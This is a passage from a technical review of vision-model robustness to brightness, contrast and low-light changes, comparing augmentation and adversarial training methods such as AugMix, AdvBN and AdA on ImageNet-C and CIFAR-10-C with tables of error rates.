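Contrast remains much harder than brightness for recent networks. *NEO* (2025) tests ways of adapting a trained network to the images it receives in use. Without adaptation, a small vision transformer had 70.4% accuracy on brightness and 16.0% on contrast, and its average on ImageNet-C was 39.6%. The best results from eight adaptation methods were 71.9% on brightness and 21.5% on contrast. A large vision transformer reached 80.2% on brightness without adaptation, so using a larger network improved brightness accuracy more than any of the eight methods.

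Accuracy is also lower on contrast than on brightness for small images. *Technical note on: Zero-Training Feature-Space Alignment via Information Geometry* (2026) compares eight methods on CIFAR-10-C. With a ResNet-50 at severity 3, their accuracies ranged from 71.7% to 82.2% on brightness and from 54.2% to 61.5% on contrast. Raising the severity from 2 to 3 lowered average accuracy by half a point on brightness and by about ten points on contrast.

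For some current models, ImageNet-C's severity levels may be too mild to tell training methods apart. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested small vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Their accuracy varied by only 2.2 points across ImageNet-C's fog severities, compared with 55.4 points across a physically based range of fog. Fog adds haze as well as lowering contrast, so this result may not apply to changes in contrast alone.

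### What blending and the consistency term add

The table of ResNet-50 scores partly separates the effects of AugMix's components. Random operations alone improve the brightness score from 65 to 61 and the contrast score from 79 to 75. Adding both blending and the consistency term brings both scores to 58. These two additions therefore account for 3 of the 7 points gained on brightness and 17 of the 21 on contrast, unless differences in training length explain some of the gain.

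Blending may help with contrast because it produces low-contrast images. For example, solarizing, one of AugMix's operations, inverts values above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a highlight pixel at 0.9 becomes 0.1, while a shadow pixel at 0.1 stays the same. Blending the result equally with the original gives 0.5 for the highlight and 0.1 for the shadow, which halves the difference between them from 0.8 to 0.4.

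Hendrycks and colleagues tested blending and the consistency term separately only on small images. On CIFAR-100-C, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10-C, random operations alone gave an error of 43.6%. The error fell to 40.8% with the consistency term added, 39.8% with blending added instead, and 35.9% with both.

The consistency term helped less reliably in later experiments. Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap*, combined AugMix with a method that adds wave patterns to training images. The consistency term raised ImageNet-C accuracy from 49.1% to 50.6% with a ResNet-50, but lowered it from 41.1% to 36.8% with the smaller ResNet-18. On Tiny ImageNet-C, a reduced version of the benchmark, plain AugMix reached 36.3% with or without the term, compared with 25.9% for standard training. The term raised accuracy on unaltered Tiny ImageNet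 images from 63.0% to 64.7%.

*How to augment your ViTs?* reports that the consistency term improved vision transformers by close to 5 points in many cases, but gave mixed results with ResNet-50s. *Puzzle Mix* (2020) replaces the term with a method of combining two AugMix images, and this method needs one extra network evaluation instead of two. Its error on CIFAR-100-C was 2.3 points lower than AugMix's.

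AugMix without the consistency term can train on one altered copy of each image, so it needs about as much compute as jitter. Worst-case training should have to outperform both this lower-compute version and full AugMix, since much of AugMix's overall gain on CIFAR doesn't depend on that term.

### Training on changes that the test contains

AugMix leaves out brightness, contrast and color operations so that ImageNet-C tests it on corruptions absent from its training, but many other methods use these operations. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) lists contrast, brightness and sharpness as the main overlap between ImageNet-C and RandAugment, a widely used set of random operations. It also names other well-known models trained on contrast and brightness changes. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) tests several ways of corrupting its training images, including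 color jitter, and settles on contrast changes with added noise.

Even with its reduced set of operations, AugMix still trains on some contrast changes. Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, list five geometric operations and four that change tone: contrast, histogram equalization, posterizing and solarizing. The contrast operation in this set is autocontrast, which stretches an image's tones to the full range. Hendrycks and colleagues removed a different contrast operation, which has an adjustable strength. Equalization also changes contrast by spreading tones more evenly across the range.

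Soklaski and colleagues also put brightness, color, contrast and sharpness back into AugMix and averaged the results over four networks.

| Measure | AugMix | With the four operations restored |
|---|---|---|
| Error, CIFAR-10-C | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| Error, CIFAR-100-C | 36.3% | 35.5% |
| Error, unaltered CIFAR-100 | 24.2% | 23.5% |
| Calibration error, CIFAR-10-C | 7.6 | 8.4 |
| Calibration error, CIFAR-100-C | 13.8 | 14.5 |

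Restoring the operations had little effect on overall error. The 0.8-point gain on CIFAR-100-C is nearly the same as that on unaltered images, so it may have little to do with corruptions. But an average over 15 corruption types could hide a large change in error on contrast alone.

### Measuring the similarity of training and test changes

Removing identical operations does not remove similar ones. Mintun and colleagues therefore measured how close each training method comes to each corruption, using the features in a network's last hidden layer. The procedure has three steps:

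1. For an image change t, such as a rotation or added noise, compute the average movement of the features: f(t) = mean over images of [h(t(x)) − h(x)], where h(x) is the list of features for image x.
2. Do the same for the corruption, averaging over 100 random versions of it.
3. Draw 100,000 changes from the training method and record the smallest distance between any of them and the corruption.

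They call the result the minimal sample distance. Suppose a corruption moves two features by (1, 0). A training method moves them by (0.9, 0.1) a tenth of the time and by (0, 2) otherwise. Its average movement is 2.03 away from the corruption, but its minimal sample distance is only 0.14.

The minimum is the better measure if a network needs to see a similar change in only a few of its training images. Mintun and colleagues tested this by training on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values. Error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

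They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with all 512 subsets of AugMix's nine operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly. Contrast had a correlation of 0.66. Brightness had the lowest, 0.27, which fell to 0.08 when a different network supplied the features.

Mintun and colleagues suggest that their features represent brightness poorly because brightness varies so much from image to image. There was also little variation in brightness error to explain, since it ranges from roughly 5% to 7.5% in their plots, compared with about 10% to 25% for contrast. The evidence that training on changes similar to a benchmark's corruptions inflates the score is therefore good for contrast but weak for brightness.

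Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 AugMix changes and ranked them by similarity to the CIFAR-10-C corruptions. Training only on the closest changes improved accuracy by about 1 point over ordinary AugMix, while training only on the most distant ones lowered it by about 5 points. Including similar changes in training therefore mattered more than how often they appeared. When worst-case training uses the same range as jitter, it mostly alters how often each change appears, so this result gives some reason to expect a small benefit. The comparison is imperfect because Mintun and colleagues selected changes for similarity to the test corruptions, whereas worst-case training selects them for high loss.

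### ImageNet-C-bar

Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, to test whether gains extend to unfamiliar corruptions. They created 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. These ten include checkerboards, sparkles, wave patterns and the distortions of light passing through water. The team chose severities that gave a standard network about the same error as on ImageNet-C.

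| Training, ResNet-50 | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-C-bar | Gain over standard, ImageNet-C | Gain over standard, ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |

AugMix kept about 60% of its gain. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to part of each image, kept only about an eighth, although the two scored almost the same on ImageNet-C. Several networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop, which suggests that the new benchmark is not simply harder.

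The gains depend on which corruptions are included. Mintun and colleagues calculate that, without the checkerboard and one type of noise, AutoAugment's error would be 57.3%, compared with 57.4% for standard training. AugMix's error would still be lower, at 54.3%.

Vaish and colleagues tested photometric overlap more directly by training networks with AugMix and with TrivialAugment. TrivialAugment applies one random operation to each image, and some of its operations overlap with those in ImageNet-C. The table shows accuracy gains over standard training. CCT is a compact transformer that begins with convolutional layers, and its AugMix training left out the consistency term.

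| Network | TrivialAugment, ImageNet-C | TrivialAugment, ImageNet-C-bar | AugMix, ImageNet-C | AugMix, ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | +4.0 | +1.1 | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| ResNet-50 | +4.2 | +1.9 | +4.2 | +4.7 |
| CCT | +6.3 | +3.8 | +3.4 | +1.9 |

TrivialAugment gained less on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C with every network, as expected if its transformations overlap with ImageNet-C's corruptions. It still improved on standard training each time, and with CCT it beat AugMix on both benchmarks. The overlap probably explains some, but not all, of its gain on ImageNet-C.

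### The case for training on expected lighting changes

Someone installing a camera outdoors knows that the light will change, and leaving brightness out of training to keep a benchmark fair would waste that knowledge. The shrinking gains on ImageNet-C-bar are not evidence against brightness training for outdoor cameras, because none of the benchmark's ten corruptions uniformly changes brightness or contrast.

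Mintun and colleagues' results partly support this reply. They found that robustness extends to changes similar to those used in training, and that adding dissimilar operations does little harm as long as training still includes one similar to the test change. Brightness jitter is therefore a reasonable choice for a user who expects brightness changes, even if it provides little evidence about robustness to blur or sparkles. The user still needs a separate test of whether the chosen range is suitable, preferably with photographs taken in the expected conditions.

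Overlap is also a smaller problem when researchers compare jitter with worst-case training over the same range, because both methods train on the same changes. Comparing either method with the original AugMix favors that method, because it trains on brightness directly. Restoring AugMix's brightness, contrast and color operations, as the house-number trial did for brightness, would make the comparison fairer.

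### Side effects of color jitter

Jitter can change performance on images whose lighting is normal. Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, asked trained annotators to mark how each ImageNet validation photograph differs from three typical images of its class. The 16 possible differences include pose, color, and darker or brighter lighting. The researchers then trained ResNet-50s with increasing jitter and calculated an error ratio for each difference:

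error ratio = error on images with that difference / error on all images

Jitter lowered the ratio for color and darker lighting but raised it for pose. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues conclude that jitter makes a network more robust to color and brightness but less robust to pose.

A higher ratio does not necessarily mean more mistakes. If overall error falls from 24% to 22% while error on images with an unusual pose stays at 20%, the pose ratio rises from 0.83 to 0.91. The lighting result is also based on few photographs. The analysis assigns each image only its most important difference, which was darker lighting for 123 images, brighter lighting for 45 and pose for 15,031. The jitter also included random conversion to grey and solarizing, so the effect on pose may not come from changes in brightness and contrast.

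In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024), jittering half the images at a strength of 0.1 improved a ResNet-50's average accuracy by 0.1%, although some classes got worse. Jittering more often or more strongly lowered the average. A strength of 0.1 keeps the brightness factor between 0.9 and 1.1, which is far too narrow to cover the ImageNet-C severities. A range wide enough to help with them may therefore reduce clean accuracy, even when the settings are chosen at random.

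Jitter can also teach a network to ignore useful color. *Planckian Jitter* (2022) replaces ordinary color jitter with realistic changes in the color of the light, and compares the two in self-supervised training, where a network learns from images without labels. Switching from ordinary to realistic jitter raised accuracy from 46.3% to 52.4% on a flower dataset and from 19.4% to 25.1% on a bird dataset. It lowered accuracy from 33.1% to 31.0% on Tiny ImageNet, where color may matter less for telling classes apart. Ordinary jitter's lower accuracy on flowers and birds is a reason to set hue and saturation ranges separately from brightness and contrast, especially if training will search those ranges for the most harmful setting.

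## Adversarial training methods on ImageNet-C

Color jitter and AugMix are the baselines for worst-case training. No published study appears to have tested worst-case photometric training directly, by training a network on the hardest brightness, contrast or gamma settings and reporting its ImageNet-C accuracy for each corruption. In the closest experiments, the adversary controls something more complicated than a few photometric settings, such as a 64-piece tone curve, the features inside a network or every pixel separately. These experiments are weaker evidence about photometric training when the adversary's changes are less like a brightness or contrast change.

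### A tone curve chosen to fool the network

The closest adversary changes only how light or dark each tone is. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *ALA*, convert an image to the LAB color space, which stores lightness separately from color, and pass the lightness of every pixel through one curve. The curve consists of T straight pieces, with T = 64 in most of their experiments. The adversary sets the slopes θ₁ to θ_T. A pixel with lightness L in piece t becomes

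L′ = (T / sum of all slopes) · [θ_t · (L − (t − 1)/T) + (θ₁ + … + θ_{t−1})/T]

A tone curve made of four pieces with slopes 1, 2, −0.5 and 1.5 moves a pixel at 0.4 to 0.55, one at 0.5 to 0.75, and one at 0.75 to 0.625. The last pixel was lighter than the second but is now darker. If all the slopes are positive, tones keep their order, and 64 pieces can follow a gamma curve closely. However, the two ends of the curve stay fixed, so it cannot add the same amount to every tone or bring black and white closer together, as ImageNet-C's brightness and contrast corruptions do.

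Huang and colleagues first tried positive slopes, then allowed negative ones because they made the attack stronger. Each attack starts from random slopes between −0.2 and 0.8 and takes 100 gradient steps. The final version also keeps every pixel between the darkest and lightest values of the original image, and penalizes slopes near zero, which would merge neighbouring tones.

With positive slopes, the attack fooled a standard ResNet-50 in 84.3% of attempts, and the final version fooled it in 97.5%. The brightness adversary of Hsiung and colleagues turned only about one in eleven of a standard ResNet-50's correct answers into errors. Choosing 64 slopes freely is therefore a much stronger attack than choosing one brightness setting, and many of the resulting images do not look like anything a brightness control could produce.

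To test the attacked images as training data, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a standard ResNet-50 on 6,000 of them and 6,000 originals. Accuracy on the lightness-corrupted images of ImageNet-C rose from 58.93% to 62.01%. This took little computation, since 100 steps on 6,000 images take about as many passes as going through half of ImageNet's 1.3 million training images once.

The three-point gain cannot be credited to the search, because the paper reports no control with random lightness curves. Such a control would have been easy to run, because the random starting slopes already define a curve. The same fine-tuning could have used images altered by those slopes before any gradient steps changed them. The paper also doesn't name the corruptions in the test or give accuracy on unaltered images after fine-tuning. The attacked images stayed the same throughout fine-tuning, whereas worst-case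 training searches for new settings as the network improves.

A small physical experiment suggests that the curves have some connection to real lighting. Huang and colleagues photographed 50 objects, computed a 16-piece attack on each photograph, and then rearranged the lights to imitate the result. The new photographs fooled the network 80% of the time. The researchers didn't try arbitrary rearrangements of the lights, which might also have fooled it fairly often.

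### A generator trained on the test corruption

Robey and colleagues report much larger gains on ImageNet-C, but they chose the variations at random. For each corruption, they trained a variation model to turn ordinary photographs from ten ImageNet classes into their ImageNet-C versions. They then trained a ResNet-50 on 50 other classes, adding three copies of each photograph made by the variation model, and tested it on the same corruption. For each copy, they set the variation model using eight random numbers between −1 and 1.

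| Test corruption | Standard | AugMix | Three random copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 26.9% | 0.56% | 53.0% |
| Contrast | 41.1% | 0.72% | 50.0% |
| Snow | 20.9% | 1.10% | 31.1% |
| Fog | 8.7% | 29.1% | 24.6% |
| Frost | 16.3% | 29.5% | 36.0% |

The generator was trained on the target corruption itself, although on different classes, so the 26-point gain on brightness shows that a network benefits from training on close imitations of the test images. AugMix was not given the target corruption. Robey and colleagues did not run their worst-of-k or gradient-search methods in this experiment, so it cannot show whether a search would have improved the results further.

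The baseline results are also doubtful. Guessing among 50 classes gives 2% accuracy, and AugMix scores well below that on brightness, contrast and snow, which suggests a fault in the evaluation, such as mismatched labels. Standard training does worse on brightness than on contrast, the opposite of the ResNet-50 results of Hendrycks and colleagues. In a separate experiment on images with brightness and snow corruptions together, standard training scored 53.3%, about twice its accuracy here on either one alone. The classes or training images may have differed, but the gap is another reason not to rely on the size of these gains.

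### Searching over brightness and contrast inside the network

An adversary can also apply brightness and contrast changes to a network's features instead of to the image. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations*, call their method adversarial batch normalization, or AdvBN. A convolutional layer produces many channels, each a grid of numbers that records where some pattern occurs. AdvBN takes the mean μ of each channel over a batch of images and changes every value f in the channel to

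f′ = δ_σ · (f − μ) + δ_μ · μ

The factor δ_σ scales the differences within the channel, and δ_μ scales its mean. If f were a grey pixel with value 0.4 in an image with a mean of 0.5, δ_σ = 0.7 and δ_μ = 1.2 would change it to 0.53. Applied to pixels, this changes the contrast and then shifts the brightness.

The change has a much less familiar effect on features. Shu and colleagues apply it after the second stage of a ResNet-50, with two factors for each of the 256 channels, or 512 in total. Six gradient steps can move each factor anywhere between −0.1 and 2.1. When they used a decoder to turn the altered features back into pictures, the pictures showed changes in color and tone, smoothed fur and missing zebra stripes. All the images in a batch share the same factors, so the search does not find the worst case for each image.

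Training starts from an already trained network and updates only the layers after the altered one, for 20 passes through ImageNet. Each update uses both the original and the altered features, and separate normalization layers for the two protect accuracy on ordinary images. With a standard ResNet-50, the mean corruption error fell from 76.7 to 72.7 and the contrast score from 71 to 66. Shu and colleagues report gains on all the corruption types, including brightness. Error on unaltered images also fell, from 23.9% to 23.0%.

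The results are less favorable when the starting point is an AugMix network. The table gives plain error rates.

| Severity | Brightness, AugMix | Brightness, with AdvBN | Contrast, AugMix | Contrast, with AdvBN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 24% | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 26% | 25% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 29% | 28% | 39% | 41% |
| 4 | 33% | 32% | 59% | 63% |
| 5 | 40% | 37% | 85% | 87% |
| Average | 30.6% | 29.2% | 49.0% | 50.6% |

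AdvBN lowers the average brightness error by 1.4 points and raises the contrast error by 1.6 points. Its overall score improves from 68.4 to 64.6 despite the higher contrast error. The gains are especially large on noise, where the error at the highest severity of Gaussian noise falls from 94% to 84%.

Shu and colleagues did not train with random factors in the same range. A related method, MoEx, replaces an image's feature statistics with those of another image instead of searching for harmful ones. Adding MoEx to CutMix, which pastes part of one photograph into another, barely changed the mean corruption error (74.8 against 74.7), while adding AdvBN lowered it to 72.1. This result favors searching, but the two methods differ in more than how they pick the statistics, and the AdvBN network was trained for 20 extra epochs.

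One comparison does control for the extra training. Shu and colleagues fine-tuned a network with AutoAugment for the same number of passes, with and without AdvBN. The mean corruption error was 68.6 with AdvBN and 72.1 without it. With Fast AutoAugment, a quicker variant, the error was 68.7 in both cases.

They also tested networks on ImageNet photographs altered by 20 Instagram filters, which are closer to everyday photo editing than the corruptions in ImageNet-C are. Standard training scored 67.2%, AdvBN 69.5%, AugMix 70.4%, and the two combined 71.1%.

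The default version of AdvBN, which uses six search steps, took about 48 hours on four consumer GPUs. A three-step version took 30 hours. Adding steps lowered accuracy on unaltered images, while accuracy on the altered test sets rose at first and then fell.

### Attributes and blur

Attribute-guided adversarial training can in principle search over any image property for which there is a formula or a generator. For common corruptions, Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues searched only over blur width and noise strength in *Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training for Robustness to Natural Perturbations*. They tested on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity and did not use ImageNet-C.

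| Training | Weather | Blur | Noise | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.6% | 69.0% | 45.5% | 71.6% |
| Search over blur | 78.4% | 75.1% | 49.3% | 75.4% |
| Search over noise | 75.0% | 73.3% | 62.4% | 73.1% |
| Search over both | 77.8% | 74.1% | 65.8% | 71.6% |

Gokhale and colleagues place brightness and contrast in the digital group but report no separate scores for them or for saturate. Searching over blur alone raised the digital average by 3.8 points, so training can improve scores in that group without including a photometric change. The experiment has no control with random blur and noise, although random sampling would easily cover a range of two settings.

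The search also has a different aim from worst-case training. It takes 15 steps toward images whose features and attributes lie far from those of the originals, while lowering the classification loss so that the label stays correct. This guards against unreadable images but also avoids some of the cases that the network gets wrong.

### Searching over the weights of an image-processing network

The fullest set of brightness and contrast scores for an adversarial method comes from Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*. Their method, AdA, passes each photograph through a network that normally compresses, enlarges or restores images. Small changes to that network's weights distort its output, and AdA searches for the changes that give the classifier its highest loss. For each image it works as follows:

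1. Add a random change to every layer of the image-processing network, keeping it small relative to the layer's weights.
2. Run the photograph through that network and then through the classifier.
3. Follow the gradient of the loss back to the weights of the image-processing network and change them to raise the loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, three times in all for ImageNet or ten for CIFAR-10.
5. If the result differs too much from the original, blend the two until it is within a fixed limit.
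6. Train the classifier on the result.

Step 5 counters the tendency of worst-case training to choose settings that erase the object. Calian and colleagues measure the difference between two images with structural similarity, a score that compares their local brightness, contrast and pattern. A search over brightness, contrast and gamma could use the same safeguard instead of a carefully chosen range.

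AdA's distorted images show both local and global color shifts. Calian and colleagues tested which corruptions AdA could imitate by searching for the network weights that best turned a clean CIFAR-10 image into its corrupted version. Two of the image-processing networks came close for most corruptions, but not for brightness or snow. AdA's search therefore includes approximate contrast changes but covers brightness changes poorly.

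The ImageNet experiments used four image-processing networks, each for a quarter of the images. DeepAugment, an earlier method, distorts two of these networks with hand-picked random operations. The table gives error rates for a ResNet-50, with only the last column measured relative to AlexNet.

| Training | Unaltered | Brightness | Contrast | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 35.8% | 63.3% | 82.4 |
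| DeepAugment | 27.8% | 33.8% | 58.2% | 73.0 |
| AdA | 26.8% | 31.7% | 48.5% | 75.0 |
| AugMix | 25.8% | 34.7% | 46.9% | 77.1 |
| AugMix and AdA | 28.3% | 33.0% | 40.5% | 72.3 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 28.4% | 33.4% | 43.6% | 70.1 |
| All three | 30.7% | 34.1% | 39.6% | 62.9 |

AdA alone is 3.0 points better than AugMix on brightness and 1.6 points worse on contrast. Adding AdA to AugMix lowers contrast error by 6.4 points but raises error on unaltered images by 2.5 points. This is the best result on ImageNet-C's contrast corruption for any adversarial method in this group. The scores are not comparable with those of Hendrycks and colleagues, because Calian and colleagues trained on images shrunk to 128 pixels to save computation. Calian and colleagues also do not report numerical scores for the saturate corruption.

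Results depended heavily on the choice of image-processing network. Using only the smallest, a U-Net with 58,627 weights, gave a contrast error of 48.4%, within 0.1 points of the result for all four together. Using only the largest, a compression network with 2.2 million weights, gave 65.3%, worse than standard training. On brightness, the four together did better than any one alone. Variety among the distortions seems to have helped there, as it did in some of the small trials with learned variation models.

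DeepAugment is only a loose random counterpart, because it uses different operations and fewer networks. Calian and colleagues tested a closer one on CIFAR-10-C by varying the number of gradient steps for a single image-processing network. With zero gradient steps, training uses only the random changes from step 1.

| Training | Unaltered | Brightness | Contrast | Mean of 15 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
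| Standard | 8.8% | 10.1% | 28.6% | 29.4% |
| Random changes only | 9.0% | 10.5% | 28.2% | 28.4% |
| 2 gradient steps | 7.9% | 8.5% | 12.6% | 17.9% |
| 4 gradient steps | 7.0% | 7.4% | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 10 gradient steps | 6.6% | 7.0% | 14.9% | 15.5% |

Adversarial search more than halves the contrast error, and two search steps are enough to reach the best contrast score. Random changes barely reduce the error, so Calian and colleagues conclude that random sampling is not enough. Their conclusion is convincing for AdA, and the result is the strongest evidence for search on any corruption benchmark described here.

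One reason to expect a smaller difference with photometric settings is the size of the search space. In n dimensions, a random direction of length 1 has a typical component of 1/√n along the direction that raises the loss fastest. For the 1.37 million weights in this experiment, that is less than 0.001, so a random change hardly ever moves the image in a harmful way. For the three settings of brightness, contrast and gamma, it is 0.58, so random jitter regularly produces harmful changes.

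Part of the gain may also come from larger distortions. The random changes have lengths drawn uniformly between zero and the limit, so they average half the limit, whereas gradient steps can reach the full limit.

Calian and colleagues mention an experiment by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter that fits this explanation. Wong and Kolter trained generative networks on some of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, then trained classifiers on generated images that were either random or adversarial. All the classifiers had average errors between 9.5% and 9.7%. When the generator already produces relevant changes, searching for the hardest ones seems to make little difference to the error.

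AdA's computation grows with the number of steps. With three steps, it needs four forward and backward passes through the classifier, including one for the final update, while jitter needs only one. Each step also uses the image-processing network. DeepAugment can prepare its images before training starts.

### Searching over AugMix's own choices

AugMax, by Wang and colleagues, has the most natural random counterpart of these methods, because it searches for the blending weights that AugMix draws at random. The search takes little compute, since it covers only the weights of three augmentation chains and the share of the original image.

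*AugMax* reports in its abstract that its full method beats earlier methods by 0.71 percentage points on ImageNet-C and 3.03 points on CIFAR-10-C. Even the smaller figure overstates what the search contributes, because the full method also uses new normalization layers. The ImageNet-C figure is an average over 15 corruptions, so it doesn't show whether performance on brightness or contrast changed. The operations AugMax blends do not include a plain brightness change, so its results are evidence about searching for difficult blends but provide little evidence about searching for difficult lighting.

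### Papers from 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers use "adversarial" or "attack" for image changes chosen without a worst-case search. For example, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) describes fine-tuning on images with Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise at fixed severities. This is ordinary augmentation because the training images do not depend on the classifier's loss.

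*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) includes random photometric changes among its attacks. The contrast and saturation factors range from 0.1 to 1.9, a much wider range than that of jitter at strength 0.2 or the adversary of Hsiung and colleagues. Contrast is changed by multiplying pixel values by a factor. The brightness formula adds a value between 0.3 and 1.7 to every pixel, which would only brighten images, often to solid white, so the value is probably meant as a multiplier. Because the settings are drawn at random, accuracy on these images is an average over the range, not worst-case accuracy.

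*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) also uses random changes. With contrast changes and noise in training, its method reached 34.9% accuracy on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-18, compared with 32.9% for the baseline. The method also trains the network to suppress features that corruption disturbs, so the 2-point gain does not measure the effect of the contrast changes alone.

### Pixel changes and the loss on contrast

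Pixel-norm adversarial training is the least photometric of these methods, and it can seriously reduce accuracy on contrast. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) and *A Simple Way to Make Neural Networks Robust against Diverse Image Corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) both report large accuracy losses on fog and contrast. Calian and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10-C show the same pattern for two pixel-norm networks, one trained on changes of up to 8/255 in each value and the other on changes with an L2 norm of at most 0.5.

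| Training | Unaltered | Brightness | Fog | Contrast | Gaussian noise | Mean of 15 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.8% | 10.1% | 17.0% | 28.6% | 49.8% | 29.4% |
| Pixel-norm, each value | 13.9% | 17.7% | 40.1% | 56.2% | 18.6% | 23.6% |
| Pixel-norm, total length | 9.0% | 11.3% | 33.9% | 44.8% | 12.8% | 17.4% |
| AdA, one network | 6.6% | 7.0% | 11.8% | 14.9% | 27.3% | 15.5% |

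Both pixel-norm networks have a lower average error than the standard network, mainly because they handle noise far better. Their errors on the contrast corruption are 16 to 28 points higher. A general loss of accuracy cannot explain this increase, since the network trained on pixel changes of limited total length is almost as accurate as the standard one on unaltered images.

Small perturbations can give a better balance. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Common Corruptions*, found overall gains after tuning the size of the pixel changes. On ImageNet, Shu and colleagues fine-tuned a standard ResNet-50 with pixel-norm training and separate normalization layers for the attacked images. Mean corruption error fell from 76.7 to 73.7, and accuracy on unaltered images rose from 76.1% to 76.6%. These overall figures could still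 include a loss on contrast, outweighed by gains on three types of noise.

Yin and colleagues (2019) explain the pattern in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad waves, which can make one side of a picture lighter than the other, and high frequencies are fine waves, which make up texture and sharp edges. Natural photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies, while random noise spreads its energy evenly and so obscures the high ones. A network trained on noise or on small pixel changes learns to rely less on high frequencies and more on low ones, which makes it more vulnerable to corruptions that disturb the low frequencies, such as fog and contrast.

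The formula for a contrast change shows why it belongs with the low frequencies. Subtracting the original pixel from the altered one gives

x′ − x = (c − 1) · (x − m)

Lowering an image's contrast adds a scaled-down negative of the image to it, so the change's energy is concentrated at low frequencies, as the image's is. A brightness shift that does not clip adds a constant b to every pixel, so the change has a frequency of zero.

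The loss on contrast may also occur because the differences left in a low-contrast image are smaller than the changes the network has learned to ignore. At a contrast factor of 0.05 and a mean of 0.5, every pixel is within 0.025 of the mean, or about 6 of the 255 steps in an image file, while the network has learned to ignore changes of 8 steps. Training requires this insensitivity only near the training images, most of which have far more contrast, but a network that carries it over to low-contrast images will have trouble telling them apart.

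Neither explanation applies to an adversary that controls only brightness, contrast or gamma. Such an adversary changes mainly the low frequencies, so training against it makes the network more tolerant of the changes that pixel-norm training leaves it vulnerable to. It also adds no fine pattern, so it does little to reduce the network's reliance on texture. Whether searching for the highest loss harms performance on contrast depends on which changes the search can make. AdA also searches for the highest loss, yet its contrast error is 14.9%, about half that of standard training.

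A photometric search could still do badly on contrast for other reasons. Its range may stop well short of ImageNet-C's factors of 0.4 to 0.05, or it may train mostly on extreme brightness. AdvBN's higher error at severe contrast shows that even a search over contrast-like factors can do badly. Generalized adversarial training also adds pixel changes to every image, so a poor ImageNet-C contrast score for that method could come from those changes rather than from its brightness and contrast search.

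## Photographs taken in low light

A gamma change can make a daytime photograph look as if it was taken at night, but it keeps most of the detail the camera recorded in good light. A camera in a dark place records less detail. A network could therefore recognize every darkened copy of a daytime photograph and still fail on a real photograph of the same street at night.

### What a camera records in the dark

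Light arrives as separate photons, and the number that reach a pixel varies by chance. If the average count is N, it typically varies by √N, which is about 1% for 10,000 photons and 10% for 100. Raising the ISO, a camera's sensitivity setting, amplifies this noise along with the signal, so the picture gets brighter but no less noisy. Darkening a clean photograph with software doesn't add this noise.

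A camera can also collect more photons with a slower shutter or a wider aperture (the lens opening). Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* that a slower shutter blurs whatever moves and a wider aperture keeps less of the scene in focus. Slowing the shutter from 1/60 to 1/4 of a second lets in 15 times as much light but also records movement for 15 times as long. A photograph taken in low light can therefore be as bright as a daytime one and still be grainy or blurred, which no brightness, contrast or gamma setting imitates.

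Even the loss of light does not follow a gamma curve. An image file usually stores roughly the light level raised to the power 1/2.2. Under that rule, cutting the light to a quarter multiplies every pixel value by 0.25^(1/2.2), or about 0.53. The table compares this with a gamma power of 1.69, which darkens a mid-grey pixel by the same amount.

| Original pixel | With a quarter of the light | After a gamma change of 1.69 |
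|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.027 | 0.006 |
| 0.4 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 1 |

Scaling about zero is thus the better model of a scene under uniformly weaker light, though real cameras follow the rule only loosely. In *Self-Aligned Concave Curve*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) examined measured response curves from many cameras. The shapes differ from the rule's, but 89.5% of the curvature values had the same sign. Cameras also reduce noise, adjust the white balance and grade the colors before saving a file. A lamp's tint can remain after this processing, and Wang and colleagues show a red-tinted night photograph of a cat that a classifier labelled as a chair.

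A night scene is rarely just an evenly darkened day scene. Street lamps and headlights leave some parts of the picture white and others nearly black, whereas a photometric change applies the same rule to every pixel.

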